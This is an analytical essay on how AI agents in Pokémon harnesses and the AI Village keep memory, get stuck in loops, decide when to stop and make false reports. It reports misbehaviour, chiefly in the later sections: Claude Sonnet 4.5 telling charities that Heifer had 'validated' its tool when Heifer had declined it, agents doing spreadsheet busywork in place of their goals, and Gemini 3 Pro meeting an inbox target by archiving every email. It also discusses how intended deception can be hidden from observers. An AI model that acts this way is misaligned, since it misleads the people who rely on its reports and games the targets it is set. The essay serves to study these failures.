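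Hu concludes that the model's bottleneck is turning pixels into a map. The word "blocked" appeared 905 times in its reasoning, compared with 264 times in *FireRed*. This fits Hu's explanation, but the count depends on the model's own descriptions because the harness did not record collisions. Memory may be just as much to blame for the model losing track of the Pokémon Center. Hu's harness replaced old screenshots with a written summary every 20 turns, so by turn 1,570 the model could have known about the building only if it had written down where it was. The model tried to keep a map in its notes, in its own notation of arrows and compass letters, but the map covered parts of the base and not the way to the town.

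Hu ran the fan-made game only once, and its opening maze is harder than anything at the start of *FireRed*, so the difference in progress does not reliably measure how much remembering the route helped. Hu plans to try *FireRed* again with its locations secretly rearranged, so that the remembered route would be wrong even though the pictures would look just as familiar.

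## Memory made of notes

Fable 5 could not find its way back to the Pokémon Center in Hu's fan-made game because it had not written down where the building was. A person who had stood in front of it would probably remember something about the place without notes. These agents do not, because playing does not change the model, and the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude cannot see earlier turns unless the harness sends them again, along with the instructions and tool descriptions.

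In a typical turn midway through the *FireRed* run that Hu describes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the harness sent about 19,800 tokens, of which the model had already received 18,700 the turn before. Anthropic charges a tenth of its usual price for repeated material, which keeps the method affordable. But each turn added about 1,100 tokens. At that rate, the 230,000 steps of Opus 4.5's run would come to roughly 250 million tokens, far more than the model could take in at once, so the harness has to discard nearly all of the history.

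### How a Village agent consolidates

Binksmith describes the AI Village's procedure, and AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) fills in some details. It works like this:

1. For about 40 actions, the harness includes the agent's whole memory, a block of text the agent has written, in every prompt.
2. The harness prompts the agent to consolidate, and the agent writes down everything it wants to keep from the session.
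3. The harness adds this entry to the end of the memory.
4. If the memory is now too long, the harness asks the agent to rewrite all of it more briefly, and rejects the new version if it is too short.
5. A fresh session starts with the updated memory. The agent no longer has the old session's screenshots or its detailed reasoning.

AI Digest counts 191,603 actions by Claude Opus 4.5 in 5,982 computer sessions, an average of 32 per session. If each session ended with the agent consolidating its memory and starting afresh, this happened about every 17 minutes of its working day. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so any information about the agent's first week that remains there has been through thousands of consolidations.

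An agent adding an entry to its memory still has the session in its context and can check what happened, so the main risk is leaving something out. When it rewrites its memory, it is mostly condensing notes about events it can no longer see. If it changes the meaning of an old note, nothing in its prompt will show the mistake.

The organisers set a minimum length for rewrites to prevent what Binksmith calls "catastrophic forgetting". In May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its notes from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. The harness rejected the rewrite and gave the minimum as 7,500 characters, or around 1,200 words. New entries have no minimum.

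The result reads more like a handover sheet than a diary. On 4 December 2026, Opus 4.5's memory opened with its email address, its working hours and the current goal. It then listed the web address of a collection of the model's short essays and a line about each of the seven the model had written that day.

### Notes in the Pokémon harnesses

On the Claude stream, the model keeps notes in files that it can add to, edit or delete, while the harness periodically replaces older turns with a summary. In early versions, Critic Claude also helped keep the notes in order. Files let an agent store far more than would fit into every prompt, but the agent has to open the right file at the right time. A Village agent doesn't have to choose what to open, because the harness shows it the full text of its memory at every turn.

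The map in Zhang's first Gemini harness also served as memory, alongside summaries and recent turns. Ordinary code filled it in, so Gemini could not forget, misword or delete the record. Claude had to put much of the same information into words, which is probably one reason the quality of its notes mattered so much.

In Hu's harness, a summary replaces the history every 20 turns. It covers where the model is, what has worked and what the model will do next. The harness also shows the model its page of notes every turn. To change anything on the page, the model must rewrite the whole page, so it has to choose what to keep at each update.

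Anthropic distinguishes between compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary of its earlier work, and a reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a handover document. The Village's procedure is closer to a reset. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early in long coding jobs as its context window filled. Compaction did not prevent this, so resets were needed. Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem and did not need them.

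### How a doubt disappears

This made-up example follows the Village's procedure. An agent looking for an event room writes an email to a library, but the email page freezes when the agent clicks "Send".

| Stage | What the agent's memory contains |
|---|---|
| Entry at the end of the session | Wrote to the library about a room for Saturday. The page froze after I clicked Send, so the email may not have gone. Check the Sent folder. |
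| After the first rewrite | Emailed the library about Saturday. No reply yet. |
| After the second rewrite | Library not interested. Try other venues. |

The library never received the email, but neither rewrite of the note is careless by ordinary standards. The first drops a detail about a web page, which looks like the least important part of the note, and the second draws a natural conclusion from a week of silence. The words that expressed doubt were the easiest to cut because the note still made sense without them. The agent is left with no reason to check its Sent folder, where the evidence remains.

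The failure at the start of the example is real. AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5, which a Claude model wrote, describes a habit of ending sessions one step too early, for instance after typing an email but before clicking "Send".

Kozobarich found the same hardening in the agents' real memories, which contained statements such as "I checked the document thoroughly" without the appropriate uncertainty. Agents often catch such mistakes within a session by comparing what they see with their record of what they did, but after several summaries only the conclusion is left. DeepSeek-V3.2 described the problem: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." A later session has little choice, because it cannot tell a note about something real from one that an earlier session made up, such as o3's list of contacts.

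### Lost, false and unread notes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet once got out of Mt. Moon by letting all its Pokémon faint, so that the game would send the trainer back to a Pokémon Center. It then concluded that it had made it through the cave and, as Engadget reports, deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon. Claude still had to cross the cave, and now had to learn it again from the beginning. A year later, Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake when it removed its description of the Victory Road switches while tidying its notes.

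Village agents more often lose information by leaving it out of their notes. Binksmith mentions an agent that stopped recording that it had a Twitter account and never tweeted again, although the account still existed.

History search, which lets an agent ask another model about old chat, can work well when the agent knows what to ask. In November 2026, Opus 4.6 was reviewing its attempt to make play money on the prediction site Manifold. According to AI Digest, it found in the Village's history that it had promised on 5 August to repay a loan and had refused two days later. But the tool cannot help an agent that does not know it has forgotten something, like the one with the Twitter account. Agents can also search without much purpose. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the history just to monitor the Village, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid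 being given work.

A false note can be worse than a missing one. In an early run on Hu's harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns, although it could have checked the note against each new screenshot, and Hu had to abandon the run. Hu then added an instruction that notes are the model's own past guesses, and that it should test any claim of being stuck by trying something. Fable 5 played with this instruction and had no similar collapse, but it is also a far stronger model, so the instruction may not be the reason.

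Larger models have had the same trouble for shorter periods. One long-time viewer of the Claude stream wrote that a single wrong assumption in Opus 4.5's notes could ruin its progress for days, but that with a good note it could play almost like a person. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 would act on a guess for hours, and considered this progress because earlier models would do so more or less forever.

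The best-documented case of distortion is in Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory, because the organisers compared the text before and after a rewrite. In spring 2026 Gemini noticed that in some threads on social networks for AI agents, the Village's agents were only talking to one another in circles, and it listed those threads in its memory to avoid wasting time on them. When it later shortened the memory, it rewrote this reminder as a warning to avoid the threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The rewrite kept the list and much the same instruction, but gave an alarming and untrue reason for it. This would not have harmed an agent that used the list only to skip threads, but it might have harmed one that tried to work out what else the warning implied, or any other agent that copied it.

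Many notes fail because nobody uses them. Kozobarich describes agents writing onboarding guides without showing them to newcomers, and recording lessons that they later had to learn again. Opus 4.6 wrote a 46-section handbook on how the Village works, and AI Digest says the model also forgets its own projects and rediscovers them. Kozobarich connects such failures with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written objects for their successors. The objects helped preserve knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them. Unused notes seem to be the main weakness of the Village's archives, since writing a document takes an agent little effort, while reading one takes up space in its context window.

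Even a note that an agent sees at every turn may have no effect. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" after it sent another agent the same feedback twice. Its memory contained a rule to check whether it had already sent a message, but the model did not do so.

### Notes that worked

Opus 4.5 recovered from a serious mistake in *Pokémon Red* because its notes were good. In the Safari Zone, it walked away without picking up a set of gold teeth that it had mentioned earlier. The park's warden exchanges the teeth for Strength, the boulder-pushing technique needed to get through Victory Road. Opus 4.5 didn't realise it had to go back until after its long search of the Cinnabar Mansion, but it then used its notes to find the teeth quickly.

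These notes suit fixed places and repeatable procedures much better than anything that keeps changing. A human player might well have forgotten the route after so long, but the notes were as accurate as when Claude wrote them. A correct note about the mansion's barriers, however, could be wrong an hour after Opus 4.5 wrote it.

Short, general rules also last well. Early in Hu's *FireRed* run, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, found a gap in it, and noted that the trainer can only cross ledges downwards. The note survived dozens of summaries, and Fable 5 never tried to climb a ledge again.

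On 25 May 2026, the organisers gave the Village agents a day to improve their own memories. The agents could not change the harness, but they could decide what to write and set up storage elsewhere, and the organisers suggested that they read current research. According to an account on AI Digest's site, written by a Claude model, many of the agents arrived at nearly the same design. They kept a short internal memory of who they were and where to look, and put everything else in files on GitHub. Opus 4.5 cut its memory from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 18,000 words to 823.

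The agents achieved these figures mostly by moving text elsewhere rather than summarising it. The figures may also be imprecise, because 500 words is only about 3,000 characters, well under the minimum for a forced rewrite. The design saves a lot of space in the prompt, but the agent has to remember to open the files, which the Village's agents had been bad at.

Some agents also tried to deal with this. Opus 4.7 put seven rules in a file to read at the start of every session and moved the stories behind them to a second file, to open only when needed. It also wrote a test of whether it could find its own notes, which revealed real faults. GPT-5.5 replaced a rule with a script that required it to fill in four fields about each chat message before sending it, and that blocked duplicates. A script is harder to ignore than a reminder, but the agent still has to run it.

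The AI-written account criticizes the agents for spending the day building memory systems instead of doing useful work. That seems unfair, since building them was the goal, but it does mean that the day's results could not show whether the systems helped. A better sign that they helped is that at least one agent still had its system six months later. The memory in AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, from December 2026, begins with commands to run at the start and end of a session and a script to run before each chat message. It also contains the 7,500-character minimum and a version of Opus 4.7's remark about rules.

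According to another line in that memory, GitHub had suspended the agent's access, so its notes were now on its own computer and in Google Docs. Once the agents moved their memories out of the harness, those memories depended on outside companies.

### The comparison with amnesia

The viewer who described the effect of a single bad note compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories and has to keep track of life by writing things down. In a questionnaire for new Village agents, Opus 4.6 wrote that its existence was like "waking up every few minutes with amnesia but being immediately fluent".

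People with anterograde amnesia usually keep much of what they knew before it began, as Claude keeps its general knowledge of Pokémon. They can follow a conversation while it lasts, but afterwards they have to rely on their notes, even when the notes are wrong.

The comparison with amnesia is too generous to the models in one way. People with severe anterograde amnesia can often still learn a skill by practising it, such as tracing a shape seen only in a mirror, even if they do not remember the practice sessions. A Claude model cannot learn this way, so after 200,000 steps it is no better at steering the trainer than it was at the start, except where it has written itself advice or still has a useful example in its context window. This helps explain why an agent can make the same clumsy mistake in its third month as on its first day.

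The comparison also leaves out that the early models often failed to use information they still had. This problem is more like inattention than amnesia, and a larger memory would not have fixed it. Viewers saw little sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalled anything from more than a few messages back, although much of it was still in the context window. The model took notes diligently but seemed to consult them at random, and people in the stream's chat used to guess whether it would read them each time.

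In other respects an agent is better off than a patient. It can reread pages of notes before every action without getting tired, and in the Village it can question another model that has the complete chat. An agent that kept perfect notes and consulted them regularly might have few of the practical problems associated with amnesia. It would still have trouble with things that are hard to put into words, such as what an item looks like on the screen.

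### Better notes or a better memory?

In May 2026, as in February 2025, Claude's memory basically consisted of a limited context window, summaries and files. It still had no way to learn permanently from play. The gains since Claude 3.7 must therefore come mostly from better use of these memory tools, together with changes to the harness and improvements in other abilities, such as vision.

Anthropic compared the files two models had kept after 14,000 steps of Pokémon, and the newer model's notes were better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had written down what characters told it as if keeping a transcript, and two of its files said nearly the same thing about two caterpillar-like Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files arranged in folders, and a page of lessons from its failures. One lesson was to throw away unneeded items before entering a cave,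 because the bag holds only 20 items. In another, Opus 4.6 recorded that a particular wall was solid along a stated range of squares, and the step at which it had confirmed this. Such a note is much safer than "no exit here", because a later reader can see what the model checked and when.

Opus 4.5's faster progress may not have come from its better notes. A model that sees the game more clearly can write more accurate notes, and one that reaches more places has more worth recording. Opus 4.5 also got better at noticing repetition within its context window, which would have saved it time even without notes. Viewers reported that it could keep track of roughly the last 15 minutes of play.

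Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, help a little to separate these things. With compaction, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent however much room Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent with the same setup. The newer models may have been better at searching, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that extra room is of little use to a model that is poor at choosing what to keep. On a related test, Anthropic changed only the memory. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score from 60.4 to 67.2 per cent, so notes helped even a model with this weakness.

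Anthropic made the most relevant comparison in its announcement of Fable 5. It had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player builds a deck over many battles, and found that access to note files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The comparison measures how much each model gains from the same kind of memory, which is close to what we want to know about Pokémon. However, Anthropic was promoting a new product and did not publish the underlying scores with the claim.

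Fable 5's play in Hu's fan-made game suggests a limit to what notes can do. It took notes at about the same rate as in *FireRed*, but it had no remembered route, so it also had to rely on its notes for a map, and they were not good enough for that.

A researcher could find out more by exchanging the notes, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the files that Opus 4.7 had written by the time it reached Mt. Moon, and giving Opus 4.7 the older model's files. If Claude 3.7 then crossed the cave easily, its main problem would have been writing good notes. If it still got lost, the main problem would have been reading the notes or seeing the cave well enough to follow them.

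## Persistence, loops and stopping

Good notes let an agent resume a job where it left off, but the agent still has to decide whether to carry on, try something else or stop. Suppose an agent has to open an online T-shirt shop and the "Publish" button does not respond. The agent might keep clicking the button, announce that it has finished for the day, switch to listing faulty buttons in a spreadsheet, or report that the shop is open because the design is ready. The shop stays unopened in each case, but the remedies differ. A reminder to keep working would help an agent that had given up, but it would lead an agent that was already clicking repeatedly to click even more.

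### When to leave a puzzle in Pokémon

During its months in the Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 made the mistake of pressing switches and checking rooms without working out which switch moved which barrier. If it had left, it would have had to come back, because the key it needed was in the building. When it found the key, viewers credited chance rather than a better method.

Leaving could do just as much harm. When earlier Claude models used Dig to escape a cave, they had to walk back and solve its puzzles again, often without a good record of their earlier solutions. They might then leave again when they reached the same difficulty, which repeated the loop.

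Deliberate fainting, which Claude 3.7 used to get out of Mt. Moon, had a similar effect and also cost money. *Gemini 2.5* describes Gemini doing the same thing instead of walking out, losing half its money each time. Fainting gets the trainer out of a cave, which may be why models kept trying it, but it doesn't get the trainer to the far side.

Opus 4.7 was quicker to change its approach when it noticed that it was stuck. This helped within a puzzle, because it tried new possibilities instead of repeating old ones. But it also abandoned whole caves and buildings that it could have finished. It left Rock Tunnel to get Flash, which it did not need, and went back and forth between several unfinished places. Each switch meant walking there and back, and it still had to solve the same problem when it returned. Leaving Silph Co. did no lasting harm, however, because it worked out where to use the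 key card on a later visit.

Leaving a room makes sense when the player needs something from elsewhere, such as a technique for cutting down a tree, but not when everything needed is already there. Players often cannot tell which is the case, so even a good player will sometimes leave too early. Claude models have also not simply become more willing to quit. One long-time follower thought Opus 4.7 was slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

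Useful persistence can look like a loop to someone watching. After losing to Misty, the second gym leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon and then won the rematch. On Cycling Road, a slope that constantly pushes the trainer south, it got stuck in a spot that was open only to the north. A person could have escaped by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness added a delay between presses. Gemini tried to escape for four hours before it found a way out using Fly, a technique that carries the trainer to any town already visited. *Gemini 2.5* notes that this trap cannot occur in ordinary play, so Gemini could not have recalled the solution from a walkthrough.

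Gemini had particular trouble when its goal looked close but the only route began in another direction. This happened in the Rocket Hideout, on a maze-like road, and at a boulder puzzle in Victory Road. Opus 4.5 had the same trouble with the lift in the Rocket Hideout. In such places the agent always seems nearly finished, which gives it a reason to try the direct route again.

### "Panic" and long contexts

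*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "agent panic" for Gemini's behaviour when its Pokémon were low on health or had few moves left. The model's reasoning repeatedly returned to healing them immediately or escaping the cave. It also stopped using the pathfinder, the helper that planned its routes, for stretches of play. Google's researchers thought the model reasoned noticeably worse at these times, and viewers in the Twitch chat learned to recognise the pattern.

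The researchers put "panic" in quotation marks and write that the model simulates it. They use the word for the text the model produced and the choices that followed, not as a claim that the model felt anything. They observed this behaviour but did not count how often it occurred. A trainer is also usually low on health deep inside a difficult cave, where the model might have played badly anyway. Zhang could separate the effect of low health from that of the location by loading the same saved game twice, changing only the health figures, and counting how often Gemini called the pathfinder.

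The researchers also noticed that once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. They call this evidence anecdotal. The model had not run out of room, since it can take in more than a million tokens. A plausible explanation is that language models are good at continuing patterns, including a long record of failed attempts. Zhang's harness limited the record by replacing the list of actions with a summary every 100 turns and shortening the summaries every 1,000 turns.

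Summaries can break a loop, but they can also preserve one. The researchers call it "context poisoning" when a false statement about the game gets into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. If Gemini corrects one copy, the others remain. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard who was blocking the way to move.

### Pausing and repeating in the Village

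In the Village's first puzzling case of inactivity, GPT-4o paused itself on successive days during the 2025 fundraiser, until the organisers replaced it with GPT-4.1 on the 12th day. GPT-4.1 stayed active, but Tekofsky says it wrote incorrect reports on the other agents' work and took on tasks that it then dropped. The organisers eventually asked it to pause too.

GPT-4.1 also repeated itself. On day 34, it was waiting for access to email drafts that o3 had marked as locked. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, an AI-written profile, it posted essentially the same message more than 40 times in 30 minutes, each time saying it was pausing its work.

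Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for much longer. AI Digest counts hundreds of nearly identical messages in which Gemini said it would wait. Some described the problem: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." Gemini had recognised the loop, but its next message continued it. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, quote Gemini describing a "compulsion" that turned its attempts to correct itself into further failures.

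The explanation for Gemini's repeated actions in Pokémon may also apply to these loops, since an agent that has just posted ten similar messages has ten examples in its prompt. Nobody has tested this in the Village, but one could do so by hiding an agent's own recent messages from its prompt and seeing whether the repetition stops.

In September 2025 the organisers gave the agents a week to help one another with such problems. The agents wrote a guide to getting out of loops and abandoning efforts that weren't working. AI Digest says the week led to some real changes, mainly that Gemini went more than 175 minutes without posting a message.

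### Spreadsheets instead of goals

o3 was rarely idle, but it was often busy with something nobody had asked for. In August 2025, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible, it spent the week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. During the previous goal, it had spent days trying to scroll through the old versions of another one. The project's blog, AI Village, teased it for being 856 rows into a "master spreadsheet" after ignoring prompts about the goal for weeks.

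The same post said that GPT-5, which had just arrived, seemed free of such habits, though it was too soon to be sure. By the end of the year, AI Digest described both GPT-5 and o3 as notorious for neglecting their goals in favour of spreadsheets.

GPT-5 first spent two weeks on a beginner's game of Minesweeper, which it never won. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, it tried to solve the game by pure logic, but a bar at the bottom of the browser intercepted its clicks on the last row. It later began collecting screenshots, archived web pages and digital fingerprints of files to prove that it had done things. Binksmith eventually intervened, and GPT-5 agreed that its "evidence discipline" was a problem.

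Agents may favor spreadsheets because there is always another row to fill in, and filling it in nearly always works. Selling a T-shirt or winning a game doesn't offer such steady progress. Memory could reinforce the habit, since an agent whose notes are mostly about a spreadsheet will probably open it again in the next session.

Memory probably doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-5 and o3 developed similar habits despite having separate memories. The way OpenAI trained them may be responsible. But the two agents worked in the same chat for months, so GPT-5 could have picked up its habits from o3.

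### Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

Gemini 2.5 Pro could be persistent. In June 2025 it spent three days working through Firefox's source code to fix what it thought was a bug. But a few weeks later, during the merchandise contest, it decided it could do nothing more by itself.

On 9 July 2025, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a website where anyone can post a page. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces the opening, in which Gemini describes itself as "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures". Gemini called the page a message in a bottle and wrote that it hoped someone from AI Digest or the Village community would find it. But much of its computer must have been working for it to write and publish the page, and most of its trouble came from misclicks.

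The next day, project staff restarted Gemini's computer and talked to Gemini until "it felt better", according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. AI Digest suggests this may have been the first mental health intervention for an AI. Because the staff dealt with the practical problem and the gloomy messages together, it is unclear whether the conversation made any difference.

AI Digest suggests that Gemini's memory partly explains its belief that it was trapped. Gemini had recorded one supposed system fault after another, so it already expected a fault whenever it misclicked. The organisers do not know whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have reached the same belief. The "panic" in Pokémon gives some reason to think it might have, because the same model produced similarly alarmed text there with a different harness and memory. In Pokémon, however, the model was responding to real difficulties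 in the game, whereas most of the bugs Gemini reported did not exist.

Gemini gave up again in December 2025. On the last day of the chess tournament, it reported "game-breaking bugs" to the Village's help desk, and the staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it accused the staff of not taking it seriously and quit the tournament. It then appointed itself the event's historian and watched the other agents struggle.

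Gemini's visible reasoning is a poor guide to why it behaves like this. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the reasoning had become relaxed and often included the phrase "easy peasy", while Gemini's chat messages and memory were as dramatic as before. They suspect that a smaller model was summarising the real reasoning and adding its own tone. If so, a cheerful or despairing line in the summary is not good evidence of what led to the next action.

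In June 2026, during a week when the agents' goal was to play games, Gemini went beyond reporting bugs and claimed that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working through its computer. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another AI-written summary, Gemini documented 58 hostile attacks and never officially played its assigned game. It then tried to publish a manifesto on the subject.

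This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. Several of them urged Gemini to test its connection before changing its firewall. It ran two simple checks, fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory. According to the blog, the conversation took nine minutes, although Gemini had held the belief for weeks. It could have run the same checks at any time, but it had only been collecting evidence that the adversary existed.

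The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks. Its false belief had kept it from trying, but didn't cause its failures when it did try.

The organisers have also asked why failure does not drive the Village's agents to worse behaviour. In *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, they suggest that impossible tasks helped push some OpenAI agents outside the Village into misbehaving. Village agents never resorted to desperate measures when asked to reduce global poverty or suffering. The organisers hypothesise that this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for succeeding, and the agents probably know this. However, an agent can hardly fail outright at reducing poverty "as much as you can", so the task may not be a good test of how agents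 respond to impossible demands.

### When is a task finished?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop too soon. During a period of short sessions with technical faults, it repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day, according to Kozobarich. It resumed work only after repeated prompting, and the organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents to continue.

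Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early as its context window filled may partly explain this, but these sessions were shorter than usual. Repeated technical failures seem at least as likely a cause.

The nudge detects only inactivity, so it would not have helped o3, which was busy with its spreadsheets. A reminder to do something may even encourage busywork. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping", because an agent always has tools and time left and it is easiest to keep posting.

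In August 2025, the agents let a plan grow without anyone deciding that it was big enough. They were on holiday between goals, and Binksmith had suggested that they think of uses for their new tool for requesting human helpers. Kozobarich traces the plan to Claude Opus 4's idea for a collective artwork visible from a satellite, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced to a scavenger hunt. AI Digest's account, written by a Claude model, attributes the scavenger hunt to o3 and says the agents first settled on a "One Photo Challenge", in which each person would send in one photograph.

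The agents praised one another's suggestions and kept adding to them. The project, now called the Global Data Mosaic, came to include:

- time capsules buried around the world, with a QR code at each location
- a story passed from continent to continent
- readings of temperature, noise and air quality
- surveys of public infrastructure
- a launch that would follow the sun across 24 time zones
- a collage of the results that viewers could zoom into

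o3 drew a flowchart and planned a dashboard, three linked datasets and a backup system for submissions by email. According to Kozobarich, the idea took only about five minutes to grow out of control. Each addition made sense given the one before it. A worldwide hunt needs locations, locations need labels, and labelled data needs somewhere to go. But none of the agents asked whether anybody would take part.

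The agents needed two days and a staff member's help to share the project's questionnaire. Most of them then found that they could not type in it, apparently because of a fault in their version of Firefox. The agents had a dashboard, processing scripts and a launch date of 20 August, but no data. The organisers gave them a new goal on 18 August.

Gemini had tested the new tool with one request, which produced the photograph of a garden. That test was more or less the One Photo Challenge.

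The agents did something similar in early 2026 while organising a park cleanup. They asked for human helpers at two parks, and nobody replied for several days. AI Digest reports that they then built a sign-up system, safety rules and templates for collecting evidence. The tendency also appears outside the Village's harness. Kozobarich compares the Mosaic with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

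Agents do better when a goal has an obvious end. In November 2025, the goal for agents in the AI Village was to "start a Substack and join the blogosphere". *The Best Lack All Conviction* lists ten agents that had started a newsletter, but describes their efforts to join the blogosphere as patchy. It is easy to check that a newsletter exists, but being part of a community of bloggers means continuing to read and reply to other people.

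Even a clear stopping point can mislead an agent. When the Village's agents had to empty their inboxes, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. This met the target but also hid any emails that needed a reply.

### Better persistence and new habits

AI Digest concluded in its review of 2025 that the newest models stayed on task much better than their predecessors. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without the messages of distress that Gemini 2.5 Pro often sent. Opus 4.5 built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet built 8.

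The improvement is probably real, but each comparison has a weakness. GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for a few weeks at most, and the blog's early impression of GPT-5 had been just as favourable. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 3 Pro still wrote as if the world were against it, though like a soldier rather than a victim. It called its tasks "operations" and managing its inbox a "war of attrition". This was a clear practical gain, since the model kept working.

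The number of exhibits Opus 4.5 made is a better measure of its output than of its success. According to AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, the agents made more than 52 exhibits, but only six were visible on the museum's public page. An agent that judged its work by what a visitor could see would have stopped making exhibits and fixed the page.

In 2026 GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky calls a new type of busy work. It didn't go idle like GPT-4o or loop like GPT-4.1. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, joined near the end of the 2026 fundraiser and soon began waiting instead of working.

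GPT-5.4 also had trouble deciding that something was good enough. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, an AI-written profile, reports that in May the model published ten explanatory videos in a day, judged them inadequate, and then spent days polishing another that it never uploaded. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* describes a related weakness in the next model as "treating rigor as the product". Earlier agents checked their work too little, but these two sometimes kept checking work that hardly anyone would see.

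GPT-5.4 could nevertheless pursue a goal for months. From July to November 2026, its task was to get its art onto the walls of people's homes. It made a website of free prints and updated it dozens of times a day, mostly without an audience. Three people eventually told it that they had put up a piece permanently. It didn't count promises to hang something as successes. One of the three had wanted bold, witchy symbols instead of the calm pictures on the site, so GPT-5.4 designed a set for her kitchen.

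By 20 November, GPT-5.4's memory contained a rule to remain in "silent standby" unless Claude Fable 5.2 gave it work or someone asked it a factual question. Its five most recent computer sessions all had "standby" in their titles. This looks much like GPT-4o's unexplained pauses, but GPT-5.4 was waiting because the organisers had put Fable 5.2 in sole charge of the agents' project two days earlier.

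## False beliefs and false reports

An agent on standby, like GPT-5.4 in November 2026, makes few claims that need checking, but busy agents constantly report what they have seen and done, and many of these reports are false. Some of the false reports in the AI Village look very much like lies. The Pokémon runs are easier to start with because a model playing alone has nobody to deceive.

### A lift in a grey wall

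After hours of searching, Opus 4.5 mistook a grey wall in the Rocket Hideout for the lift. At least once, it did so after correctly identifying the real lift. A long-time viewer thought the model was especially likely to misidentify an object as the thing it was looking for. The model gained nothing from the mistake, and the viewer did not think it was choosing what to notice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for tea in *Pokémon Blue* because of what it remembered from the game's remakes, not because of a picture. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the belief returned at several points, and that Gemini also tried to give the guard tea, which it could not have had. Google's researchers attribute fixations like this partly to the list of goals Gemini kept and partly to Guidance Gemini, the copy meant to point out hallucinations.

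Gemini's belief about tea was probably harder to correct than Opus 4.5's belief that a wall was a lift. Opus 4.5 could find out it was wrong by walking into the wall, but Gemini could not rule out tea by searching a building, because there was always somewhere else to look.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

In the Village, other agents and people outside may act on a false statement, so it matters how the statement came about. Suppose an agent says in the chat that it has emailed a library, but it never sent the email. The agent's records could show any of several explanations.

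| Type of falsehood | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Error | The screen said "Message saved", and the agent read it as "Message sent" |
| Hallucination | Nothing suggests that the agent wrote to the library |
| Self-deception | The agent's notes say the email failed, but its reasoning ignores this |
| Intended deception | The agent's reasoning says the email failed and that it will claim otherwise |

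A researcher needs the screenshots to tell an error from a hallucination, and the agent's notes from that time to recognise self-deception. Intentional deception is directly visible only if the model writes its intention in its chain of thought. Otherwise, it looks the same as self-deception.

*New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI and misinformation, makes these distinctions differently. It treats hallucinations as confident falsehoods from systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. Its opening example is a Google search summary that presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. By the table's standard this was an error, because the system had a source and misjudged it.

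The survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a system does not have to literally have beliefs or goals to deceive. An agent that regularly tells people convenient falsehoods could count as deceptive even if its reasoning never mentions a plan to mislead them.

### The Heifer International emails

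The best-documented false claims in the Village began with the benefits website that Claude Opus 4.1 built for the poverty goal in October 2025. AI Digest's summary of the goal says that no charity replied to the agents' emails about it, but Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, found that one did, and traced what the agents made of its answer:

1. Two representatives of Heifer International, a charity that works against hunger and poverty, wrote back separately. One turned down Opus 4.1 and the other turned down Claude Sonnet 4.5.
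2. Opus 4.1 understood its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool".
3. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof".
4. In its own emails, Sonnet 4.5 began to claim that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the website loaded, although o3 had done that. In another email, the tester was Heifer's senior director.
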